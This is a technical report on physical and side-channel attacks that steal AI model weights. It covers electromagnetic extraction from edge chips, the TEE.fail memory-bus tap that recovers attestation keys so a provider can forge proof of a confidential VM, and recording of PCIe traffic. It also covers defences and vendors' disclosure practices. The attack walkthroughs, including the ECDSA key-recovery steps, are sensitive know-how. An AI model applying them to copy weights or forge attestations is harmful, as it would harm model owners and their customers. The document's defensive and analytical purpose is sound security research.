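A partial copy can also be useful. The attacker can keep the early layers he has recovered and train the rest. Qaiss and colleagues found that he then needs fewer labelled images to match the original. Such a copy is better than one trained from scratch for designing *adversarial examples*, which are slightly altered images that cause the victim's model to make mistakes.

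### What realistic noise does to the attack

These figures assume perfect measurements. A little noise raised the number of traces needed for the small classifier about a hundredfold. To estimate realistic noise, the researchers adjusted their simulation until it reproduced BarraCUDA's success on the Jetson Nano. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet without being given the earlier weights. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's. Recovering the complete first layer would therefore take well over ten million traces.

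This is strong evidence that better equipment and patience alone will not turn BarraCUDA into a way to steal whole models. It is weaker evidence about models with 8-bit integer weights, which are common on edge chips and the only kind the Edge TPU accepts. Integer sums are exact, so the rounding problem largely disappears. Kraken recovered a complete first layer of 8-bit weights with 40 to 120 times fewer traces than this simulation used, although it relied on chosen inputs. Qaiss and colleagues left integer models to future work. Language models with around a hundred layers would be much harder to steal in either format.

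### Masking and shuffling

*Masking* splits each secret value into random parts, called shares, so that no single share reveals anything about the value. Suppose a chip does arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 255. To hide the weight 5, it could use a random number, 200, as the first share and 61 as the second, because 200 + 61 = 261, which wraps around to 5. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the chip multiplies each share by 3 separately and gets 88 and 183. These add up to 271, which wraps around to 15, the correct product.

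The chip draws new shares for every run, so the signal from either share alone has no stable relationship with the weight. The attacker has to combine measurements of both, which takes more traces. Masking with two shares at least doubles the multiplications. It is also hard to apply between layers, where the chip has to determine whether a sum is negative without recombining the shares.

*Shuffling* runs the operations in a new random order each time. If a chip shuffles nine multiplications, the one the attacker is targeting occurs at a given moment in the trace in only one run out of nine. As a rough rule, this reduces the correlation to a ninth, so the attacker needs 81 times as many traces unless they combine all nine moments. Shuffling adds few calculations, but it can't be used on a chip that performs all nine multiplications at once.

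*Kraken* recommends masking or shuffling against attackers with close physical access. Neither can simply be added to an Edge TPU, because the chip executes a fixed set of operations that Google's compiler prepares in advance and has no conditional branch instructions.

### Adding protection to an existing Edge TPU

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) move the protection into the model's training, so a developer can apply it without changing the chip or its firmware. The developer trains several versions of each layer that have different weights but compute nearly the same function. For every batch of training examples, the software picks one version of each layer at random and updates only those, so every version learns to work with every version of the neighbouring layers. A training penalty pushes the versions' weights apart.

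During use, the device again selects a random version of each layer for every input. With two versions of each of ten layers, there are 1,024 possible combinations, so the attacker's traces come from a mixture of models.

Because the Edge TPU cannot skip unneeded versions, the researchers used multiplication to select one. In fully connected layers, the chip multiplies the chosen version's weights by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. In convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, the compiler requires fixed weights, so the chip runs all the versions in random order and multiplies the unwanted results by 0.

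The main cost is speed, as the table shows for three image classifiers.

| Model | Protected layers | Versions | Change in accuracy | Running time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network for handwritten digits | All | 2 | +0.6 points | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Two-layer network for handwritten digits | All | 8 | −0.5 points | 5.1 times | 4.3 times |
| Small network for colour images | All | 2 | −0.5 points | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
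| EfficientNet | First two | 3 | −0.3 points | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

Training also took longer, from about twice as long for two versions to 30 times for eight versions of the digit network.

To check for leakage, the researchers compared traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs. A statistical score above 4.5 means the two groups differ detectably. With two versions of the digit network and 100,000 traces, the highest score in the second layer fell from 312 to 101. In the first layer, it fell only from 155 to 152. The researchers attribute this to the input, which reaches the first layer unaltered and which the defence does not hide.

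Eight versions with a much stronger penalty brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5, although the highest remained slightly above that. The first layer still reached 42. This test used only 20,000 traces, and scores grow with the square root of the number of traces. At 100,000 traces, the first layer would probably score about 94 and the second about 10.

By the same rule, if the defence reduces the score from 312 to 101, an attacker needs roughly 9.5 times as many traces for equally clear evidence. That delay is useful if the attack already takes ten days, but not if it takes an hour.

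The leakage test may also overstate the protection. Any version of a layer works with any version of the other layers, so an attacker needs only one version of each. If the attacker could tell from the signal which version the chip had selected, they could sort the traces by version and attack each version separately. Convolutional layers give the attacker more opportunities because the chip runs every version on every input. Trying to extract the weights would test the protection better than a leakage score does.

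### Protecting only some layers

A developer can reduce the overhead of protection by protecting only part of a model. The first layers are a natural choice because attackers recover weights in order. To attack the third layer, they need its inputs, which they can calculate only from the weights of the first two. The deeper layers are already harder to attack. Protecting the early layers also prevents an attacker from using their weights as a starting point for training a copy.

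The EfficientNet test followed this approach. The highest leakage scores fell by 71% in the first layer and 49% in the second, so an attacker would need roughly 12 times as many traces for the first layer and 4 times as many for the second. Later layers also leaked less, because they received randomly varying results from the protected layers.

The model grew by only 4%, but the time to process each image rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. That is slower than running the unprotected network three times, so most of the delay must come from how the Edge TPU handles the selection rather than from the extra multiplications. A camera that previously processed 51 images per second would drop to 16. The researchers expect lower overhead on chips that can select a version directly.

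If the company took the first layers unchanged from a public model, the developer should start the protection at the first layer the company trained. An attacker can download the weights of the public layers and use them to calculate the inputs to that layer.

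## Tapping the memory bus of confidential computing systems

The people who run a data centre can open the servers they rent out. Confidential computing encrypts a workload's data in the server's memory so that they cannot read it. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that records the encrypted traffic between processor and memory on recent Intel and AMD servers. On Intel machines, it recovers the key used to prove that the server is secure. An operator with this key could persuade a customer to send model weights to an unprotected computer.

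### What a customer checks before sending weights

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a protected area inside a processor. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. A company can therefore move an existing model server into TDX or SEV-SNP with few changes.

A distant customer also needs to know that the server really uses this protection. *Attestation* is a signed proof of what hardware and software is running. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, explain that it lets customers check the hardware, firmware and code before they send anything secret. For weights on a rented GPU, the exchange could go as follows:

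1. The company uploads the weights in encrypted form and starts a confidential virtual machine.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software and signs it with a key that Intel or AMD has certified.
3. The GPU signs a similar report on its own identity and firmware.
4. The company checks both signatures and sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The company never sees the machine, so its decision in the last step rests entirely on the signatures.

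### Protected and exposed paths on NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs and kept it in Blackwell. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to get data from a confidential virtual machine to the GPU, which cannot read the machine's encrypted memory directly. In the first, the virtual machine puts an encrypted copy in a *bounce buffer*, a region of ordinary memory that anyone on the host can read, and the GPU fetches the copy and decrypts it internally. In the second, the hardware encrypts the data on PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU, so no extra copy is needed. The second method works only if the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them support it.

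| Where the data is | Protection in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| The CPU's main memory | Encryption by the CPU |
| PCIe link between CPU and GPU | Encryption |
| The GPU's main memory (HBM) | Access control, but no encryption |
| NVLink between Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode | None, except that the link is hard to tap |

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says the weights are unencrypted in HBM because encryption would slow every read too much. It warns that someone who probes the hardware or gets around the firmware could still copy the weights. Probing HBM is difficult because its chips sit in the same package as the GPU and have no socket where an attacker could insert a tap.

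NVLink traffic is not encrypted in Protected PCIe, a mode for using several Hopper GPUs together, according to release notes quoted in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Jain and colleagues also describe NVLink traffic within a confidential system as encrypted, which is therefore too broad. A respondent in the thread confirms that a physical attacker could compromise the data, but argues that the attacker would struggle to get equipment that decodes NVIDIA's private protocol, would probably have to alter the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. The respondent describes the missing encryption as a deliberate trade of security for speed.

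Outsiders can check only part of this design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the driver's operating-system kernel module is the system's only open-source component. The researchers had to infer how some other parts work.

### Repeated values in encrypted memory

TEE.fail exploits the *deterministic* encryption that current server processors use for CPU memory. The encrypted form of a block of data depends only on the data, its address and a fixed key. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same encrypted value crosses the memory bus both times.

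Suppose that a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 again to one address.

| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that varies with each write |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7C1E | 7C1E |
| Second | 1 | A930 | A930 |
| Third | 0 | 7C1E | 41D8 |

An observer of the deterministic version cannot decrypt 7C1E, but he can see that the third value equals the first. If he knows that the program started with 0, he knows the third value is 0. By watching the program handle known values, he can build a dictionary of encrypted values and their plaintexts.

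A dictionary works only if there are few possible values. Model weights are a poor target because the processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights. Even if the attacker could narrow every weight to 1,000 likely values, a block would have 10²⁴ possible contents. A dictionary works much better against cryptographic programs, which often handle a secret in small pieces.

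Intel's original SGX, on PC processors, varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up when it raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte for servers. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so it would not have fit in the older design's encrypted memory. The weaker encryption helped make confidential computing practical for large models.

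### From a memory tap to an attestation key

The researchers built an *interposer*, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals to a recorder. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The setup cost less than $1,000, while earlier research had estimated that tapping a memory bus would cost about $170,000. This drop is a reason to be cautious about the argument that NVLink is safe because taps are hard to get, although NVLink's much faster signals would make a tap harder to build.

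The TEE.fail interposer could read only one of the server's memory channels, so the attack also requires control of the host's operating system. The researchers modified that system to place the data they wanted on that channel and to pause the protected program at useful moments. A data-centre operator has both this control and the physical access needed to install the interposer, but an outside customer renting a virtual machine has neither.

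The target on Intel servers was the program that certifies other attestation keys. It signs with ECDSA, a standard method that uses a permanent private key *d* and a new secret number *k* for each signature. The signature contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

and *z* is a fingerprint of the signed message. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number. Anyone who learns a single *k* can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

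*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r*

For example, suppose that the numbers wrap around at 23 and that *z* is 3, *r* is 4, *s* is 20 and *k* is 5. Then *s* × *k* − *z* is 97, which wraps around to 5. The private key must be 7, because 4 × 7 is 28, which also wraps around to 5.

The attacker infers *k* from how the program uses it. To save time, the program first calculates a table of intermediate results, then reads *k* a few bits at a time and picks the matching table entry. If it read four bits at a time, the table would have 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* would need 64 lookups. Chuang and colleagues recovered a key from a single signature. They recorded the encrypted table entries as the program created them, then recognised each entry when the program later picked it, which revealed the corresponding bits of *k*.

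Writing *constant-time* code, whose running time does not depend on the secret, does not prevent this. The researchers extracted signing keys from such code on a server with an AMD Zen 5 processor. AMD had added a feature to these processors that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it does not stop someone from reading the memory bus. Reading a whole table for each lookup, which would hide a model's tokens from cache attacks, might fail against a memory tap for the same reason.

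Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, preceded TEE.fail. WireTap used a passive interposer to recover an SGX attestation key from servers with the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM used an active interposer, which makes two addresses lead to the same memory location. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of these interposers at between $50 and $1,000. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. It tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors, and Intel also lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6 as affected.

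### A forged proof for a rented GPU

Chuang and colleagues could use the key from one Intel server to sign attestations for any computer, including one without a TEE. Intel's system rated the server as fully up to date, so customers had no warning. The attacker has to open only one server, which doesn't have to be the one that later runs the customer's model.

Suppose a company asks a GPU provider for a confidential virtual machine. The provider starts an ordinary one and signs a false statement that TDX is protecting it. The company checks the signature and sends the decryption key for its weights. The provider can then copy the weights from memory and read every prompt. This copy is complete and exact, whereas months of electromagnetic measurement might recover only a few layers.

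The company would also check the GPU's attestation. The researchers passed this check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to break the GPU's encryption or extract an NVIDIA key. The attestation shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running in confidential mode, but not which computer it is in. To establish that the chip is connected to the right virtual machine, the company presumably has to trust the software in that machine, and the forged CPU attestation hides what that software really is.

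In the demonstration, a notebook service and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. The researchers did not steal a company's private weights, but doing so would need no further technique.

The attack can also recover secrets without forging anything. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, stores one master key in the protected memory of every participating server. Chuang and colleagues tapped a single server, recovered its private key and used it to obtain the master key. An AI company that gives all its rented servers the same decryption key for its weights takes a similar risk, because one compromised server would expose every encrypted copy.

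How much this matters depends on who owns the hardware. Chuang and colleagues were mainly concerned with blockchain networks that let anyone add a server, even one at home. A large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose customers if an employee tapped its machines. A small GPU provider may lack both the physical security and this deterrent.

### Vendors' replies and location checks

The researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, according to CyberInsider. The findings became public on 28 October. Intel wrote in an announcement that day, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also called them out of scope in a bulletin the same day, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and said it planned no mitigations. CyberInsider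 reports that all three companies acknowledged the findings and were considering mitigations, which is hard to reconcile with AMD's bulletin.

These limits leave a gap in NVIDIA's system. NVIDIA's white paper presents PCIe link encryption as protection against physical attacks. But NVIDIA relies on Intel's and AMD's processors to protect the virtual machine at the other end of the link, and neither company promises protection against an attacker with a probe.

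Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for better hardware, partly because Intel has already discontinued the version of SGX that resisted such attacks. Intel recommends a memory integrity mode on its newer processors against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. The mode would probably do little against TEE.fail, since a passive tap changes nothing in memory.

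Customers can instead check where a processor is. Intel notes that a platform's owner can identify the certificates of the machines under their control. A customer could then accept attestations only from listed processors in guarded buildings, and reject signatures made with a key taken from a server elsewhere. Several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checks of a server's location. These checks should slow the model very little, but they require the customer to trust whoever guards the building, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

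### Hermes: rebuilding a model from PCIe traffic

Without confidential mode, a physical attacker can copy a model without forging anything. In 2021, researchers presented Hermes, an attack that passively recorded traffic on the PCIe link between a computer and its GPU. According to Jain and colleagues, the recording alone was enough to rebuild a neural network without loss.

The attack works because the weights cross the link unencrypted when a server loads the model. The recording is a stream of bytes, so the attacker must work out where each layer begins and the shape of its matrices. AI software makes this easier by storing weights in large continuous blocks and using them in a predictable order.

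Hermes exposes the model directly, but encrypting the PCIe link should protect a customer who uses confidential mode on a trustworthy machine. TEE.fail lets an attacker forge the attestation that a machine is protected, and a customer who relies on a forged attestation is again exposed to Hermes.

### CloakLM: disguising the layout of weights

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, published in June 2026, to make such recordings harder to use. The software runs on existing GPUs and works with vLLM and the PyTorch framework. It limits how much an observer can extract from PCIe traffic, shuffles the weights within and between layers, and scatters them across the GPU's physical memory. The model server keeps a map of the weights' locations so it can still access them in their normal order, but someone who copies the raw memory doesn't get that map.

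This can help where confidential computing does not, since the weights in HBM are unencrypted even in confidential mode. However, CloakLM moves the weights without hiding their values, so an attacker might match pieces of an adapted public model to the public weights, as in LeftoverLocals. A 64-kilobyte piece would contain about 32,000 16-bit weights, far more than a match would require if the shuffling left them in order. A model unrelated to any public model would be much harder to reassemble.

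Jain and colleagues say they aim to make attacks harder, not to guarantee secrecy. Their threat model excludes attackers who have fully compromised the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the server's firmware, who can read the map of memory addresses, or who can alter the GPU kernels that run the model. CloakLM therefore offers no protection from a malicious host administrator. It is better suited to a company that trusts its provider's software but worries about a tapped link or another machine that can reach the GPU's memory.

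Jain and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models and report performance close to that of an unprotected server. This is plausible because a GPU can read scattered memory quickly if each piece is large enough. The limit on PCIe traffic could matter more for models that keep part of their weights on the host.

### The performance cost of confidential mode

Most AI inference still runs without confidential computing. Jain and colleagues attribute this partly to the added latency, citing earlier estimates of about 10–20%. The overhead must vary between models, because the GPU multiplies unencrypted weights at its normal speed and the extra work falls mainly on data entering or leaving the GPU.

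Suppose encrypting and copying data adds 0.5 milliseconds per token. A small model that needs 2.5 milliseconds per token would slow by 20%, and a larger one that needs 10 milliseconds by 5%. A server that often moves data between the GPU and the host would slow down more. Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware should reduce the delay on systems that support it, because the data no longer passes through a bounce buffer. Forough and colleagues still list the overhead of confidential GPUs for large language models among the field's open problems.

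They also cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, in which 18% said their organisations already used confidential computing in production and 57% said theirs were testing it. The survey covered every kind of workload, so it does not contradict the claim that most AI models run without protection.

Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data without trusting the hardware, which would defeat a memory tap. But Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at between 100 and 10,000 times, so a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

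## How vendors handled disclosure

Intel and AMD consider TEE.fail outside the scope of the protection they promise customers. NVIDIA did not accept the leak between MIG partitions as a security issue, although it had earlier accepted a CVE for performance counters that revealed about as little, and released new drivers to address it in February 2019. Whether a downloadable update could fix a leak and whether the vendor had promised protection from that kind of attacker predict the vendor's response better than the leak's severity does.

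### The cases side by side

A dash marks a detail that the researchers and vendors do not appear to have published.

| Case and finder | Reported | Published | Embargo | Coordinator | Vendor's verdict | CVE | Remedy and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters (Naghibijouybari and colleagues) | – | October 2018 | – | – | NVIDIA: low severity | CVE-2018-6260 | Drivers, February 2019 |
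| LeftoverLocals (Trail of Bits) | 8 September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | 130 days | CERT/CC | AMD: confirmed | CVE-2023-4969 | AMD: optional mode, from May 2024 |
| GATEBLEED (Kalyanapu and colleagues) | May 2023 | 2025 | At least 19 months | – | Intel: confirmed | None known | Lenovo firmware, June 2024 |
| BarraCUDA (Horvath and colleagues) | – | 2023 | – | – | NVIDIA: prevent physical access | None known | None |
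| TPUXtract (Kurian and colleagues) | – | 2025 | – | – | Google: – | None known | None |
| TEE.fail (Chuang and colleagues) | April to August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 2 to 7 months, depending on vendor | – | Intel and AMD: out of scope | None known | None |
| GPUBreach (Lin and colleagues) | 11 November 2025 | April 2026 | About 5 months | – | NVIDIA: might update its 2025 notice | None known | Advice to turn on ECC |
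| GPUThor (Lin and colleagues) | 29 April 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 118 days | – | NVIDIA: new notice, 21 August | None known | No patch |
| PAGE404 (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | – | 2026 | – | – | NVIDIA: not a security issue | None known | None |

The table omits Intel and Canonical's removal of Spectre protections from Intel's GPU software because nobody reported a new flaw in that case.

None of the five embargoes in the table ended with a finished fix from every affected vendor. Lenovo released its firmware before the GATEBLEED paper came out, but the firmware did not protect servers from other makers. AMD had only planned a fix when LeftoverLocals became public.

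### Deadlines and who can enforce them

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, but it sets no fixed deadline. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, has separate guidance for flaws that affect several vendors. It recommends that the parties bring in a coordinator if needed and release their advisories together, so that one vendor's announcement does not expose another's customers.

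Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendors have a patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the remedy requires changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range for disclosure deadlines.

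Under CERT/CC's 45-day default, LeftoverLocals would have become public on 23 October 2023. CERT/CC aimed for 11 December instead, and Trail of Bits later postponed publication another 36 days, to 16 January 2024, at the vendors' request. The delay helped device makers that use Imagination's GPUs, because they received a new driver kit in December. It did not help AMD's customers, who would otherwise have been warned twelve weeks earlier not to share a GPU with untrusted users.

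GPUThor would have become public on 13 June 2026 under the same default, or on 28 July with a 90-day limit. NVIDIA responded at the end of the embargo with a notice, which should take less time to prepare than a driver update. The researchers also warned Google, Microsoft and Amazon before publication, so the cloud companies may have made better use of the delay by changing their settings.

Nobody can force researchers to keep to any of these dates. CERT/CC decides when to publish its own note, but the researcher who found the flaw can publish at any time. In its disclosure policy, NVIDIA asks researchers to let it investigate and fix a flaw before they publish, and welcomes public discussion once it has released an update or advice. The policy sets no deadline for either, so a researcher who waited would never publish if NVIDIA decided that neither was needed.

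A coordinator can also help with a rejected report. Many vendors assign CVEs for their own products, but if one declines, CERT/CC will assign one to an eligible flaw that it coordinates. It also publishes the vendor's objections. Nazaraliyev and colleagues mention reporting PAGE404 only to NVIDIA. CERT/CC might have taken the case, although it turns away reports when it considers the flaw too minor or thinks its help would add little.

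### What each vendor's rules cover

NVIDIA's policy explains much of the CVE column. The company assigns a CVE when it has resolved an issue in its product code and customers must download the fix. The performance counter issue qualified because customers needed a new driver. The Rowhammer flaw behind GPUBreach and GPUThor does not qualify, because it is in the memory chips and customers can turn on ECC without downloading anything. But GPUBreach also exploited values that NVIDIA's driver failed to check. If NVIDIA fixes that with a new driver, the driver flaw should qualify for a CVE under the policy.

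NVIDIA's second kind of announcement, the *security notice*, may come without a complete set of patches. The company issues one when a published flaw has attracted attention or working attacks are likely. Its *Security Notice* (2018) on the performance counters appeared on 9 November, four days after the researchers' university publicised their work. The Rowhammer notices of 2025 and 2026 follow the same pattern.

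According to the policy, NVIDIA's severity scores reflect an average over many kinds of installed systems, and NVIDIA warns that the risk to a particular customer may differ. For the counters, the average presumably included many single-user desktop computers, which helps explain the low score.

NVIDIA's policy has no clause on side channels or physical attacks, so its staff judge each report separately. Under the policy, NVIDIA guarantees no particular outcome and may leave some issues unaddressed.

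In their replies to TEE.fail, Intel and AMD both said that attackers who tap the memory bus are outside the scope of their confidential computing protections. They do not exclude leaks between programs in the same way. AMD accepted LeftoverLocals as a vulnerability, and Intel confirmed GATEBLEED, though it has no known CVE.

Google paid a $600 bounty for GPUBreach, a flaw in another company's product, which suggests that it saw some risk to its own cloud service. It also received the TPUXtract report as the maker of the Edge TPU, but no decision on that report is known. When Google's security researchers find flaws in other companies' products, they normally give the vendor 90 days to fix them.

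### What EU law has required since September 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. The reporting duty covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026), so it applies to GPUs that NVIDIA sold years ago.

Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and *actively exploited* vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives the deadlines for an exploited vulnerability:

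1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.
2. A full notification within 72 hours.
3. A final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available.

This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used a flaw in a system without its owner's permission, and the Act's preamble exempts flaws found in good-faith research. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* also concludes that an unexploited flaw does not have to be reported, even if it has no fix yet. The researchers in these cases attacked their own or rented machines, so none of the published findings would have required a report.

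Because the law requires evidence, it is more likely to reveal fault attacks than side-channel attacks, even if criminals use both equally often. A program that reads leftover local memory or times its own operations leaves almost no evidence, while Rowhammer against a card with ECC causes crashes and a rising count of corrected errors.

If a vulnerability were exploited during an embargo, the manufacturer would have 24 hours to report it to one national response team, whatever it had agreed with the researcher. That team normally passes the information to its counterparts in other member states, but may hold it back for a time on security grounds. The Act gives an ongoing coordinated disclosure as an example.

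The Act also lets anyone, including manufacturers, voluntarily report any vulnerability. This could give researchers another route when a vendor rejects their findings. However, the new EU platform will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, but an *exploitable* vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. Vendors will therefore have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to argue that a side-channel attack works only in a laboratory.

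### Is a coarse leak a vulnerability?

The leak NVIDIA accepted in 2018 was no finer than the one in PAGE404, which it called coarse-grained. In the 2018 leak, a spy read performance counters to learn the size of a network's input layer or which website a neighbour had opened. In PAGE404, a spy on the GH200 learned which language model a neighbour was running and roughly how much text it processed. The most likely reason for the different verdicts is that the 2018 leak was easier to fix, although NVIDIA has not said so. A driver could close the performance counters to ordinary users, but giving each partition its own migration counters would require a new chip.

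Vendors need some threshold for assigning CVEs. Programs that share hardware always slow each other a little, and a CVE for every measurable delay would make it harder to find the flaws that operators can mitigate. Vendors could reasonably leave out the 20-bit-per-second channel through host memory, which failed on several models and configurations.

Whether a leak breaks a vendor's promise would be a better test of whether it is a vulnerability than how many bits it carries. NVIDIA advertises its MIG partitions as fully isolated, and customers who rely on that would want to know that another tenant on the same GPU can tell which model they run. By this test, PAGE404 is a vulnerability, though one with a low severity score.

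### Do strangers share the hardware?

The argument that tenants who distrust each other do not share hardware depends on how cloud companies assign it, and neither side has produced much evidence. Nazaraliyev and colleagues write that expensive machines like the GH200 often serve users who may not trust each other, but name no provider that puts competing customers on one chip. Trail of Bits could not confirm how large clouds divide their GPUs, and the NVLink test on Google's cloud involved only machines the researchers had rented themselves.

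NVIDIA's argument gives operators a way to stop attacks across NVLink, which fail if untrusted users have no access to connected GPUs. It does not work for PAGE404, because MIG is meant to let several users share one GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues add that tenants on systems with several GH200 modules could still affect each other through the driver without sharing a physical link.

NVIDIA could resolve much of this by publishing which arrangements it considers safe for tenants who distrust each other. Cloud customers could then ask their provider for one of those arrangements. At present, they would have to find NVIDIA's statement about NVLink in a research paper.

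### Attackers who can open the machine

Vendors' case for excluding physical attacks is strongest for products like the Jetson. NVIDIA never promised that a Jetson's owner would be unable to measure it. Even camera makers, who cannot guard their products once they are sold, know when they choose the chip that customers will be able to open the case.

Confidential computing is different because the operator it is supposed to keep out can usually open the server. Customers cannot guard a machine in someone else's building, so NVIDIA's advice to Jetson owners would not help them. Intel and AMD had stated before TEE.fail that physical attacks were out of scope, and they kept to that position. But a customer who reads that the technology keeps out the operator could easily miss that this holds only if the operator does not tamper with the memory slots.

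### Learning of a flaw without a CVE

Researchers also object that customers may never hear about a flaw that has no CVE. Many companies look for known weaknesses with software that checks their machines against lists of CVEs, so a flaw without a CVE does not show up.

GATEBLEED supports this objection. Anyone whose affected server came from a maker other than Lenovo had no entry to search for and no update to install. GPUThor is weaker support because, although it has no known CVE, NVIDIA published a notice, the press covered the attack, and the research consortium OSG told its members which settings to change. Without a CVE, operators probably wouldn't hear about a less dramatic problem, such as a slow leak of model names.

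A CVE does not guarantee protection or complete information. AMD's customers could look up LeftoverLocals by its CVE number, but they still had to turn on an isolation mode themselves. The overview in CERT/CC's note listed AMD, Apple and Qualcomm but omitted Imagination, some of whose GPUs also leaked data.

### Repairs that tenants never hear about

A cloud company can sometimes fix a flaw by changing a setting on thousands of servers, without customers having to do anything. Under NVIDIA's policy, when a flaw in its own cloud services can be fixed without a customer download, the company normally credits the finder on an acknowledgements page instead of issuing a CVE. The fix protects customers from then on, but a company that kept private weights on the service has no easy way to find out that they were at risk before.

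Withholding details can also hide the lack of a fix. Lin and colleagues did not name the two cloud companies that left ECC off by default, in order to protect the companies' customers. Publishing the names would have helped attackers choose targets, but omitting them meant that customers of either company could not learn from the paper that the warning applied to them.

Customers can check some settings for themselves. Enabling ECC reduces the available memory on an A6000 from 48 to 45 gigabytes, so a customer who notices the drop can guess that the provider has turned it on. Customers may see no sign that a provider has moved a tenant away from a noisy neighbour or updated the host's firmware. Providers could publish such changes after completing them, when the information would help customers more than attackers.

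*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a leak through network traffic rather than hardware, in which packet sizes and timing revealed conversation topics. McDonald and Bar Or say they warned 28 model providers, and that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed fixes while others declined or never replied.

The EU's reporting duty does not close this gap, because it applies to whoever makes a product and markets it under their own name. A cloud company that only rents out NVIDIA's cards does not appear to be the cards' manufacturer.

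### Attack code before a repair

Nazaraliyev and colleagues have published the code for PAGE404, and the GPUBreach code is public too. Lin and colleagues plan to release the GPUThor code in November 2026, including the parts that work against ECC. None of these flaws has a complete fix.

Publication lets other researchers check the results and test more hardware, but it also helps people develop stronger attacks sooner. Lin and colleagues chose the A6000 for GPUBreach because attack code for that card was already available from GPUHammer, and a criminal group could have started from the same code. Within a year, the researchers had gone from damaging a model to copying one.

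Owners of existing cards may never get a repair, so it makes more sense to base the release of attack code on whether operators can protect themselves than to wait for a repair. Operators can largely protect themselves against GPUThor if they change their settings and stop sharing the vulnerable cards before the code comes out. Against PAGE404, they can put tenants on separate machines. NVIDIA can hardly object to the release of the PAGE404 code while it maintains that the leak is not a security issue.

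## Blanket and per-workload mitigation: what each costs

An operator can apply a remedy on every machine or only for the jobs that need protection. The better choice depends on how much the remedy slows a job, how much of the work is sensitive, and how reliably the operator can identify the sensitive jobs. Some remedies are available only to the operator, so the victim cannot decide whether to use them.

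### The remedies compared

The table lists the main remedies from the eight cases, along with exclusive use of a machine, which is an alternative to all of them. A dash marks a missing measurement.

| Remedy | What it protects | Default | Level | Measured cost | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted performance counters (NVIDIA) | Signs of a neighbour's activity | On | Host | – | – |
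| Isolation mode (AMD) | Data left in local memory and registers | Off | GPU or partition | – | – |
| ECC on an RTX A6000 | Weights and page tables, against bit flips | Off | GPU | 3–10% slower AI inference | *GPUHammer* |
| Linux protections against processor flaws | Data of the kernel, programs and virtual machines | On | Host | – | – |
| Spectre protections in Intel's GPU software | Secrets in the same process | Off in recent Ubuntu packages | Host | Up to 20% of performance | Unclear; Canonical's bug report gives the figure |
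| Resetting Intel's matrix unit between programs | Signs that a model used the unit | Only proposed | Host | From under 2% to 30% slower | Kalyanapu and colleagues (estimates) |
| A separate copy of the model for each program | Prompts and replies | Off | Program | Almost 32% more memory | Gao and colleagues |
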